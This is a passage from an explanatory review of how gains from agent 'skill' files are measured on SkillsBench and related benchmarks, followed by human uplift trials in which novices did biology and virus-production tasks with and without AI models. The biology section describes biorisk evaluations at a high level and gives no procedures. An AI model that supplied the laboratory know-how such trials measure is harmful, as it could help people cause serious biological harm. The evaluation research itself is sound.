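Other evidence suggests that content matters more than length. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) replaced the body of a skill while keeping its name, and the largest gains collapsed. Changing the name while keeping the body mostly preserved the gains. In SkillsBench, scores rose by only 0.7 points on the tasks with the longest skill documents, although there were just five such tasks. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%, which is hard to attribute to a longer prompt.

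A skill file's length can still hurt performance. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested web-development skills against a control with the same number of bytes and found a negative effect on average. Whether the harm came from the length or the content depended on the model.

*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) independently reran 30 SkillsBench tasks, five times each per condition, and also found large gains. GPT-5.5 rose from 31.3% without skills to 67.3% with them, a gain of 36.0 points with a 95% interval from 20.7 to 52.0. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 26.0% to 50.7%. The intervals are wide because Xu and Wu treated the 30 tasks, not the 150 runs per condition, as the independent observations. They also rewrote the skills in four styles, from general principles to step-by-step checklists, and every style kept at least 70% of the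 original gain.

### Rules that appeared only in the skill

A skill can follow the rules against leaked answers and still give the agent information that it could not work out by itself, however capable it was. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the instructions, skills, reference solutions and test code of SkillsBench tasks. In three tasks, the tests enforced a requirement that was explained in the skill but missing from the instructions.

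In one task, the agent must calculate the distance from an earthquake to the nearest plate boundary. The instructions require projections from GeoPandas, a Python mapping library, but don't specify which one. Every projection flattens the globe onto a plane and so distorts some distances. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three ways and submitted each result to the official tests, which allow an error of 0.01 km.

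| Method | Distance (km) | Difference from the accepted answer (km) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great-circle distance on a sphere | 3,552.98 | −325.29 | Fail |
| Web Mercator projection | 4,152.56 | +274.29 | Fail |
| EPSG:4087 projection | 3,878.27 | 0 | Pass |

All three methods identify the same earthquake. The great-circle distance is the shortest path on a sphere, so it is the closest of the three to the real distance on the ground. The accepted answer is 9% longer. The skill specifies the projection EPSG:4087, which an agent without the skill would have to pick by chance. The average score was 3.8% without the skill and 71.2% with it.

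Li and colleagues had used the same task to illustrate a failure of domain knowledge. They attributed an agent's answer of 3,562 km to a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary. But that answer is within 0.3% of Zhang and Long's great-circle distance, so the agent probably measured correctly by a method that the tests reject.

The second task asks for an Excel workbook with formulas. The tests read only the results stored in the file, and Python libraries that write formulas usually don't calculate them. Zhang and Long made two workbooks with identical formulas, but stored the results in only one. That workbook passed all six tests and the other passed three, although Excel would calculate the formulas in either workbook on opening it. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving.

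The third task is to find days of flooding, but its description does not define a flood. The skill gives the US National Weather Service's threshold for minor flooding and a rule for applying it to daily maximum levels. Zhang and Long found this gap by reading the code and did not test it with sample answers.

The three tasks gained 68.4 points on average. Zhang and Long analysed 8,769 public runs, grouped into 1,531 cells, where a cell is one configuration on one task. The average gain was 17.6 points, slightly different from the official 16.6 because the runs came from more configurations and a somewhat different set of tasks. The three tasks account for 66 cells, so their share of the total gain is

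(66 × 68.4) / (1,531 × 17.6) = 17%.

Excluding the three tasks leaves 1,465 cells, with a mean gain of 15.3 points. Correcting the instructions would probably have a different effect from dropping the tasks, since the skills may also contain helpful advice. If the three tasks gained nothing after the correction, the mean over all cells would be about 14.6 points, and if they gained as much as before, it would remain 17.6. Zhang and Long published corrected instructions but did not rerun the agents with them.

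Whether such gains should count depends on the rule. Saving calculated values in a workbook is good practice, since other programs may need to read them, but knowing which projection the test's author used helps only in passing the test. Both earn equal credit on SkillsBench, and Li and colleagues advise skill authors to focus on details that the tests depend on and an agent couldn't infer.

Other tasks may have the same problem. Zhang and Long suspected two more and found no fault in them, but they did not audit the two tasks with the largest gains. *SkillAxe* (2026) also reports that SkillsBench tests reject correct solutions that take a different approach. It regraded outputs with a model that was given the instructions and files but not the tests or the skill. This avoids hidden rules, but it relies on a model's judgement.

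### No-skill runs with 48 skills

OpenHands comes with its own skills. Zhang and Long examined the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs that the benchmark's maintainers had extracted. Of the 184 runs with task skills, 155 also listed the same 48 built-in skills. So did 4 of the 6 runs that were supposed to have no skills.

The baseline in those four runs was therefore "no skills for this task". This is reasonable for someone who already uses OpenHands, because they would have the built-in skills anyway. It becomes a problem when comparing scaffolds, or when the built-in skills appear more often in one condition than in the other. Six runs are too few to tell how often the built-in skills appeared without task skills, because the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 96%.

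The built-in skills could also make the right one harder to find. In the prompts that listed built-in skills, the task's own skills made up only 2% to 13% of the entries. Three models ran both on OpenHands and on their developer's own scaffold, and the average gain was 15.3 points on OpenHands and 20.9 on the developers' scaffolds. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored on OpenHands.

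| OpenHands minus developer's scaffold | Score without skills | Score with skills | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | +4.7 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.9 | −8.1 | −7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.2 | −8.0 | −5.8 |

For GPT-5.5, the gain is smaller in OpenHands because the unaided score is higher there. For the other two models, the unaided scores are close across scaffolds, but the scores with skills are 8 points lower in OpenHands. A crowded list might explain these lower scores, but not GPT-5.5's higher unaided score. The scaffolds also differ in many other ways.

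### Cells that cannot gain or cannot lose

Li and colleagues report that skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, and they looked through the runs for reasons. They suggest, for example, that some skills recommend methods too heavy for the task. But before explaining a loss, it helps to check how many tasks could have shown one and how many losses would occur by chance.

Each cell has at most three runs per condition, so many cells start at exactly 0% or 100%. Zhang and Long counted the outcomes by starting score:

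| Unaided score in the cell | Cells | Lower with skills | Same | Higher with skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 921 | 0 | 519 | 402 |
| Between 0% and 100% | 400 | 135 | 69 | 196 |
| 100% | 210 | 71 | 139 | 0 |
| All | 1,531 | 206 | 727 | 598 |

Skills could not lower the score in the 921 cells where the agent failed every unaided run, or raise it in the 210 where it passed every unaided run. Scores fell with skills in 13% of all cells, but in 34% of the 610 cells where a loss was possible. In the 400 cells where the score could rise or fall, gains outnumber losses 196 to 135, a much smaller lead than the overall 598 to 206.

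That 34% overstates the harm, because many of the losses are probably luck. Of the 210 cells with a perfect unaided score, 71 (34%) did worse with skills. If the agent passes these tasks 87% of the time and the skill has no effect, the chance that at least one of three new runs fails is 1 − 0.87³, which is also 34%. Skills with no effect could therefore produce every loss in that row.

To test each task, Zhang and Long shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels among the runs in each cell many thousands of times and checked how often the shuffled data produced an average change as large as the real one. They accepted that about one in ten flagged tasks could be a false alarm. Of the 83 tasks with usable data, 30 improved significantly and none got significantly worse. Among the 13 tasks whose average change was negative, the smallest p-value was 0.14, even before correcting for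 the number of tests.

One of the losses that Li's team explained was a 5.6-point drop on r2r-mpc-control, a process-control task. In Zhang and Long's data, the same task gained 14.3 points in one batch of runs and lost 9.7 in another, with identical skill files. The batches used different models and scaffolds, so the difference may not be pure chance, but it makes a general explanation based on the skill's text less convincing.

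The absence of significant losses doesn't show that skills are harmless, because the test could detect only large ones. For a task that agents pass about half the time, with 18 configurations and three runs per condition, the standard error of the gain is

√( 2 × 0.25 / (3 × 18) ) = 0.096, or nearly 10 points.

A true loss would have to be about 24 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and larger after correcting for 83 tests. With ten runs per condition, the uncorrected threshold would fall to about 13 points. Some of the losses seem real, since cells that appeared to lose also did slightly worse on runs that Zhang and Long had set aside.

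### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule can change both the size of a gain and which model seems to benefit most. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, scored the same runs in two ways. Each of their 842 tasks has a list of k requirements, and a model acting as judge gives each requirement a mark r of 1 (met) or 0 (not met). The two scores are

partial credit = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

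all-or-nothing = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k.

The second score is 1 only if the agent meets every requirement. The table shows four of the eight models, scored on the files they produced.

| Model | Partial credit, without → with skill | Gain | All-or-nothing, without → with skill | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8 → 85.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 → 40.9 | 19.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9 → 84.1 | 7.2 | 20.0 → 36.8 | 16.8 |
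| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8 → 79.2 | 7.4 | 8.9 → 18.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3 → 70.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 → 12.6 | 5.8 |

With skills, all eight models gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points under partial credit, but Opus gained more than three times as much as Haiku under all-or-nothing scoring. *SkillForgeBench* concludes that stronger models are better at using the guidance in skills to complete tasks fully.

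Much of this difference comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If every task had six requirements and an agent met each one independently with probability p, its all-or-nothing score would be p⁶. Putting the partial-credit scores into this formula gives a rise from 26% to 40% for Opus and from 7% to 12% for Haiku, or gains of 14 and 5 points. This model accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two gains, although it assumes that both agents handle every requirement in the same way. Opus gains more because it was already close to meeting all the requirements, so a small improvement completes many more tasks.

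The ratio gives a third result, in which the two models gain almost equally. Opus's all-or-nothing score rose by a factor of 1.88 and Haiku's by 1.86. All-or-nothing scoring is the right choice for a user who can't use an unfinished job, and for that user Opus does benefit more. But that larger benefit is weak evidence that Opus follows a skill's instructions better.

SkillsBench also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which magnifies the effect of the hidden rules. The agent that answered 3,562 km in the earthquake task passed seven of the eight tests but scored zero. With partial credit, it would have scored 87.5%, and learning the right projection could have added at most 12.5 percentage points.

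The choice of requirements also affects the measured gain. Li and Zhou's team ran an agent with and without each skill and had a model draft requirements from the differences. Two experts then revised the drafts. These requirements partly measure whether the agent worked as the skill prescribes, so some of the gain comes from how they were chosen.

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 public skills. They scored each solution separately on whether it achieved the goal and whether it followed the skill's conventions. With the skills, Opus 4.8 rose from 93.3 to 97.5 on goals and from 59.8 to 88.0 on conventions. The second gain is nearly seven times the first, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues say such a gain is expected by construction. An agent can't be expected to follow a company's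 preferred naming rules without seeing them.

However, the small gain on goals is mostly a ceiling effect. The skills closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score on goals and 70% of the gap on conventions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71% and 72%. Measuring how much these skills help agents achieve goals they would otherwise miss would require harder tasks.

### Dependence on the baseline in FinSkillBench

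Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, tested skills for investment management on 12 kinds of task. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the average score rose from 36.6 to 52.8 out of 100, a gain of 16.2 points. The gain varied widely between kinds of task:

| Task | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an optimal portfolio | 24.7 | 71.9 | 47.2 | 0.63 |
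| Estimating losses in a market shock | 1.7 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 0.27 |
| Explaining what drove a company's results | 25.6 | 32.2 | 6.6 | 0.09 |
| Translating a request into settings for a tool | 80.3 | 87.2 | 6.9 | 0.35 |
| Extracting figures from company filings | 68.1 | 67.8 | −0.3 | −0.01 |

Bek and colleagues suggest skills can help a lot when the unaided score is near zero and very little when it is near the ceiling. They recommend reporting gains separately for different baseline levels. The low starting scores left room for large gains but didn't guarantee them. Portfolio choice and explaining results started within a point of each other, yet one gained seven times as much as the other. Some of the correct explanations depended on data the agents didn't have and a skill can't supply.

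In a second scaffold, Hermes Agent, the same skills produced a reported gain of 32.5 points, double the gain in the first. The unaided score was 35.4, almost the same as in the first scaffold, so a different starting point can't explain the larger gain. Bek and colleagues point out that Hermes loaded the skills' tools as ready-made Python functions, which made them easier to use. The set of models also differed slightly.

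The 32.5-point gain also comes from comparing two different mixes of tasks. Tasks about company accounts, which benefited least, made up 25% of the unaided Hermes runs but 45% of the runs with skills. The gain is about 30 points if both conditions are weighted by the with-skills mix, which the first scaffold also used, and about 37 if both are weighted by the unaided mix.

In both scaffolds, the runs without skills also lacked the financial tools. An agent asked for an optimal portfolio had neither the instructions nor the program for calculating one, so the gain combines the effects of both. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would take four conditions: neither resource, the documents alone, the tools alone, and both together.

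## Using the gain to decide which skills to keep

A skill that helps one model may be unnecessary for the next, so people who run skill libraries have to decide which skills to drop. Keeping them all can lower an agent's performance. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a library of about 100 skills for AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. On the harder set of 417 tasks, the model's success rate fell from 52.5% without the library to 49.9% with it. The difference is only 11 tasks and could be chance, but there is no sign that the full library helped.

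In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues argue that dropping every skill whose gain is near zero removes the wrong skills, and that the decision should depend instead on the model's score without the skill. In *Improving skill-creator*, Anthropic similarly advises skill authors that a model may no longer need a skill once it passes the tests without it. Anthropic applies this mainly to skills that supply a missing ability. A skill that records a team's preferred way of working stays useful for longer, because a better model still can't guess those preferences.

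### Two reasons for a gain of zero

*Beyond Gain* sorts skills into three main states, each for one particular model:

| State | Unaided score | Aided score | Gain | What the library should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The skill works | Low | High | Large | Keep it |
| Absorbed: the model can do without it | High | High | Near zero | Retire it for this model |
| Uncovered: neither supplies the capability | Low | Low | Near zero | Repair it, or keep it for other models |

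Both kinds of zero gain are common. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 software-engineering skills with four combinations of agent and model. In 2,711 of 3,920 comparisons, adding the skill did not change the result. The agent passed every check both with and without the skill in 1,313 of these, and failed the same checks both times in the other 1,398.

*Beyond Gain* proves that no reformulation of the gain can separate the two states. The proof takes four steps:

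1. Take any measure that equals zero whenever A = U.
2. A skill with A = U = 0 gets a value of zero, and so does a skill with A = U = 1.
3. A rule that looks only at this measure receives the same input for both skills, so it must give both the same verdict.
4. The library should keep the first skill and retire the second, so the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

The proof covers the gain, the logarithm of A/U and, on a task with only one skill, the leave-one-out and Shapley values. Normalized gain and the log-odds difference have the same problem, since both give zero to a skill with scores of 5% and 5% and to one with 95% and 95%. In the *Beyond Gain* data, 18 skills had A = U = 0 and 82 had A = U = 1, so any rule of this kind makes at least 18 mistakes on those 100 skills. The two scores together show which of these skills to keep, but subtracting one from the other loses that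 information.

More runs make a rule more likely to wrongly retire a skill that the tasks don't cover, because the skill's true gain on those tasks is close to zero. Suppose a model passes a task 10% of the time with or without the skill, and the rule retires any skill whose measured gain is less than 10 points from zero. With three runs per condition, the rule retires the skill only if both conditions have the same number of passes, which happens 59% of the time. With 100 runs per condition, it retires the skill about 97% of the time.

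### What a 10-point rule removed

To see how often this happens, *Beyond Gain* drew skills at random from a public collection. For each skill, a language model wrote a task that stated a goal without revealing what the skill teaches, and a hidden list of requirements. The finished dataset has 1,251 skills. Four open models attempted each task with and without the skill. The scores are the average share of requirements met, counting only those that test the skill's content.

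The main results are for Qwen3.6-27B on 844 skills whose tasks passed a validity check. The researchers counted scores of at least 70% as high and scores under 40% as low. They then applied three rules:

| State | Skills | Retired if the gain is under 10 points either way | Same rule, but only if A is at least 70% | Retired if U is at least 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill works | 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
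| Absorbed | 271 | 166 | 166 | 209 |
| Uncovered | 73 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 302 | 27 | 1 | 14 |

The gain rule from *Not All Skills Help* removed 57.5% of the uncovered skills. It removed between 59% and 65% when the target was one of the other three models.

The zero in the last column follows from the definitions. A skill counts as uncovered only if U is under 40%, so a rule that requires U to be at least 80% can't remove it. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 124 skills that had two tasks each, applied the rules to one task and judged the skill's state from the other. In the 29 cases where the skill was uncovered, the gain rule retired it 45% of the time and the unaided-score rule 14% of the time. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 31-point difference is wide, from 7 to 52 points.

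A rule that retires a skill only when the gain is small and the aided score is high also solves the problem. Shaposhnikov and colleagues had suggested a similar condition, under which a library drops a skill once the agent solves its task both with and without the skill and the difference is negligible. The two-condition rule retires fewer absorbed skills than the unaided-score rule. Of the 49 skills that only the unaided-score rule retires, 39 still raise the model's score by at least 10 points. Someone who wants the best possible results would keep those 39, even though the model does well without them.

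How much harm the gain rule does is also debatable. Deleting an uncovered skill does no immediate harm, since the model fails with or without it. *Not All Skills Help* designed its rule to prune a library for a known kind of work, using 15 sample tasks, and in that setting a skill that never helps is clutter. Before retiring any skills, it also splits those whose effect varies widely between tasks, which requires more than one task per skill. A public library differs because its curator never sees most users' tasks and a deleted skill won't get repaired. *Beyond Gain* attributes harm to such mistakes but does not measure it.

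Researchers tested the rules on SkillsBench and found no difference in their effect on the average score. Deleting the 18 skills that the unaided-score rule retired changed the score by +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +2.7. Deleting the 31 that the gain rule retired changed it by −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +1.7. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points, so the test could detect a large loss.

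Almost all of the gain rule's choices in that experiment resulted from all-or-nothing scoring. For 28 of the 31 skills, no run met every requirement in either condition, so both scores and the gain were zero. With partial credit on the requirements that tested the skill, the model averaged about 56% on these tasks without help, and the skills still raised its score.

### High unaided scores on easy tasks

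A high unaided score may only mean that the task never required the skill. For example, one skill tells agents never to use the catch-all type "any" in TypeScript code. The model avoided it even without the skill, so passing that requirement was weak evidence that it had learned the rest of the skill.

*Beyond Gain* therefore accepts a task only if the skill raises the score of at least one of the other three models by more than 10 points. If the skill helps another model, the task presumably requires something the skill contains. Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 80% unaided on 424 tasks, which seemed to show that it no longer needed a skill for them, but only 52.6% of those tasks passed this check.

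A task that fails the check isn't necessarily easy, because the other models may all have absorbed the skill too, or the skill may be badly written. Adding models lets more tasks through. Checking with one model let through 61% to 74% of the tasks that passed with all three, and checking with two let through 85% to 90%. A task can also pass by luck, since the largest of three noisy gains will sometimes exceed 10 points. The check is proposed as an alternative to the with-versus-without gain, but it still requires measuring that gain on another model.

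*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) handles easy tasks differently, in a system that manages a skill library while the model is still training. The model attempts each task several times, and the system randomly supplies or withholds each relevant skill. The system retires a skill only if the gain is zero or negative and the success rate without that skill is clearly above two thresholds. One is a fixed minimum, and the other is the model's usual success rate on the same type of task with no such skills. The second threshold is higher for easier types of task, so the system doesn't retire a skill just because the tasks are easy.

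A single task is also a noisy measure of a capability. In *Beyond Gain*, the reliability of the unaided score across two tasks for the same skill was 0.41. For the gain it was only 0.15, the usual weakness of a difference between two correlated scores. The researchers estimate the error variance of an unaided score as

0.053 / t + 0.036 / (t × r),

where t is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task. Running one task three times gives a standard error of about 25 points. Three tasks run once each bring it down to 17 points, while unlimited runs of a single task would leave it at 23. By their estimate, switching from one task with three runs to three tasks with one run each would cut wrong verdicts from 16.1% to 11.4%.

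The decision to keep or retire a skill also has to be made separately for each model. For 37% of the skills, the unaided-score rule retired the skill for at least one of the four models and kept it for another. *Beyond Gain* therefore recommends hiding a retired skill from the model that no longer needs it rather than deleting it for all models.

The dataset probably overrepresents uncovered skills. Its makers discarded 859 skills because their tasks were too easy for Qwen3.6-27B, and many of those were probably absorbed. Correcting for this lowers the uncovered share of the skills that the gain rule retires from 17.9% to 9.9%, but the rule still retires about 57% of the uncovered skills.

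### Lord's paradox

*Beyond Gain* compares the choice between A − U and U to a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. A university weighs its students in September and again in June. Neither the boys' average weight nor the girls' has changed. One statistician compares the average changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys ended up heavier.

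Suppose the boys average 70 kg and the girls 56 kg, and that over the year students move, on average, halfway back towards their own group's average. A boy who starts at 63 kg is light for a boy and ends at 66.5 kg on average, while a girl who starts at the same weight is heavy for a girl and ends at 59.5 kg on average. The second statistician finds this 7 kg difference, although the average change in both groups is zero.

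Many authors conclude that the two statisticians are answering different questions. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) argues that this isn't enough, because researchers still have to decide which question matters. According to the paper, both methods can estimate the same causal effect under the right assumptions, but tend to be biased in opposite directions in observational data. In randomized experiments, the two methods estimate the same effect.

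The comparison with skills is therefore loose. Nobody can randomly assign students a sex, but an evaluator can supply or withhold a skill at will, so the gain, A − U, is a sound estimate of the skill's effect on the test. The gain shows whether a skill helps a model now, but to find out whether the model could manage without it, an evaluator needs the unaided score, U, on a task that requires the capability.

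The gain is also better for comparing skills. A high aided score may come from a strong model or a lenient grader, and subtracting U removes much of that influence. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), which measured the gains from 58 skills in professional use, points out that scores can rise while gains shrink as models improve. If an old model goes from 40% to 60% with a skill and a new one goes from 85% to 90%, the aided score rises by 30 points, but the skill's contribution falls from 20 points to 5. An author who looked only at the aided scores would miss that drop when deciding whether the skill is still worth maintaining.

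### Loading skills only where the baseline is low

A library could load a skill only where it seems likely to help, instead of retiring it. Zhang and Long tested this on the SkillsBench runs. Their simplest rule loads a task's skills only if the agent's unaided score on that task is below 80%. Two others use a statistical model that predicts the gain from the unaided score, the agent's scaffold and features of the skill files. The more cautious one also skips skills that seem likely to do harm. A fourth rule picks whichever condition scored higher, with or without skills.

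They first replayed the recorded runs, giving each rule the aided score where it loaded the skills and the unaided score where it didn't. They then repeated this with the condition labels shuffled, as they had when testing for losses. Shuffling erases any real effect of the skills, so an unbiased evaluation should show no improvement. Finally, they set aside one run per condition, applied the rules using the other runs, and scored the rules on the runs set aside. The table shows the improvement over always loading skills, in points, with 95% intervals for the last test.

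| Loading rule | Recorded runs | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided score below 80% | +2.7 | +3.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Predicted gain | +2.8 | +6.1 | −0.1 (−1.0 to +0.8) |
| Predicted gain and low risk of harm | +1.7 | +5.5 | −0.9 (−2.0 to +0.2) |
| Whichever condition scored higher | +5.5 | +9.5 | −1.7 (−3.0 to −0.3) |

The first three rules seemed to improve scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points on the recorded runs, but they also seemed to improve scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points on the shuffled data, where there was no effect to find. On the held-out runs, they produced no detectable improvement. The shuffled figures may be higher because shuffling moves successful runs with skills into the baseline, which gives the rules more lucky scores to pick from.

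Zhang and Long explain the false improvement with a simple case. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time, with or without the skill. It passes all three unaided runs with probability 0.7³, or 34%. The 80% rule then skips the skill and takes credit for a score of 100%. Otherwise it loads the skill and scores 70% on average. The rule's expected score is

0.343 × 100 + 0.657 × 70 = 80.3%,

or about 10 points more than the agent's true pass rate. The rule uses the same three lucky runs twice, first to decide and then to score the decision. If it skipped the skill and ran the task again, the agent would pass 70% of the time and the improvement would vanish.

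The SkillsBench data show this regression to the mean. Where agents scored at least 80% unaided, skills appeared to lower the score by 20.8 points, but the loss on the held-out runs was 0.1 points. Where skills had appeared to do harm, the average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9 (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9). Anyone who changed a skill library in response to each apparent loss would therefore mostly be reacting to luck.

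Predicting the harm is difficult too. Given one case where the score fell and one where it didn't, the statistical model ranked the first as riskier 88% of the time. Checking whether the unaided score was above zero achieves 85% on the same measure, because a score of zero can't fall. Among cases where a loss was possible, the model was right 62% of the time, and 55% on tasks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

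Selective loading can still work if the decisions and the scores come from different data. *Not All Skills Help* estimated each skill's effect on 15 sample tasks, then hid skills on new tasks if they seemed harmful on similar ones. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on 168 AppWorld tasks from 69.9% to 77.4%. Hiding the skills that seemed most helpful lowered it by 4.7 points, so the improvement didn't come merely from a shorter prompt. The estimates for individual skills are much less reliable. A rule about checking contacts before requesting payments seemed to raise success by 50 points on some tasks and lower it by 67 on others, but each estimate came from only 12 runs. Even a skill with no effect would almost always show a spread of at least 40 points, by the paper's calculation.

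In the held-out test of the 80% rule, skipping skills where the unaided score was high didn't improve performance or measurably reduce it. A library could therefore skip those skills to shorten prompts, though this could lower the average score by up to about 0.9 points. Zhang and Long note that their rule only approximates the one in *Beyond Gain*, which measures the unaided score on separate tasks and checks that those tasks require the skill.

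## People with and without an AI model

In a human uplift trial, a person takes the test and the resource is an AI model. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them about equally skilled on average.

Governments and AI companies use trials that compare people with and without an AI model to judge whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Other researchers use them to find out whether AI makes people more productive. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that the term "uplift" implies an improvement, which a trial may not find.

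### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. The research group Active Site ran the trial in summer 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

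The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

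The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 | 1.25 |

The 95% interval for the first ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The interval for the gain in points is roughly −10 to +7.

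So few people completed every core task that both groups scored near zero. In the internet group, 71 of 76 people failed at least one. If AI had taken all 71 from no progress to one step short of finishing, the score would not have changed. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

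The trial was still informative despite the floor, because the AI group's score could have risen but didn't. The researchers had expected a gain of 22 points and the forecasters a gain of 15, both well outside the interval of −10 to +7. For these people and these models, the trial makes gains that large very unlikely, but it provides little information about the ratio.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier pilot from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to improve the results, and Anthropic saw no sign that it did.

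### Progress short of completion

On cell culture, where both groups scored well above zero, the 13.5-point gain has a 95% interval of about −2 to +29. A one-sided test for a benefit gave a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17.2 points and the p-value 0.025. But people knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

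The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps to measure partial progress. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. These results overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this overlap and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

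Because completion was so low, Hong and colleagues also added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the analysis uses the results of individual tasks, and the AI group did better on four of the five.

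The evidence therefore suggests that the models gave a modest benefit, mostly by helping people start tasks and get further in them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, so some of them may have missed help that the models could have given.

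### The model alone

A trial done entirely on computers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities gave novices hard biology questions from eight benchmarks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer tasks, each in only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

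AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two scores is about 3.4, and the gain is about 12 percentage points. The odds ratio and the ratio of scores are fairly close when scores are low, but the difference grows as scores rise. For a group that scored 50% without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a score of 81% with it, which is 1.6 times as high.

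The two trials used models from the same period, so better models can't explain the difference. In a task done on a computer, the text a model writes can itself be the answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it is wrong.

One benchmark, a long virology task, showed no gain from AI. People scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, so the control group already had the most useful document. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

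The researchers also tested the models by themselves. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, a model alone scored 60.5% and people with AI scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. If people had simply handed in that model's answers, they would have scored higher. With M as the model's score alone, the gain splits into

A − U = (M − U) − (M − A).

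The first bracket is the model's lead over unaided people, and the second is how much is lost when people work with the model. On the molecular biology test, that loss was 24 points. People may have asked poor questions, consulted a weaker model or overruled a correct answer. Most people with AI access tried to check what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

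The models alone did not always outscore people with AI. On a test about human pathogens, people with AI scored 41.3% and the average model 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, people with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the people had internet access and could consult several models over a long session, whereas each model got a single prompt. A few participants also found questions from this exam posted online, so leaked answers may have contributed to the higher score.

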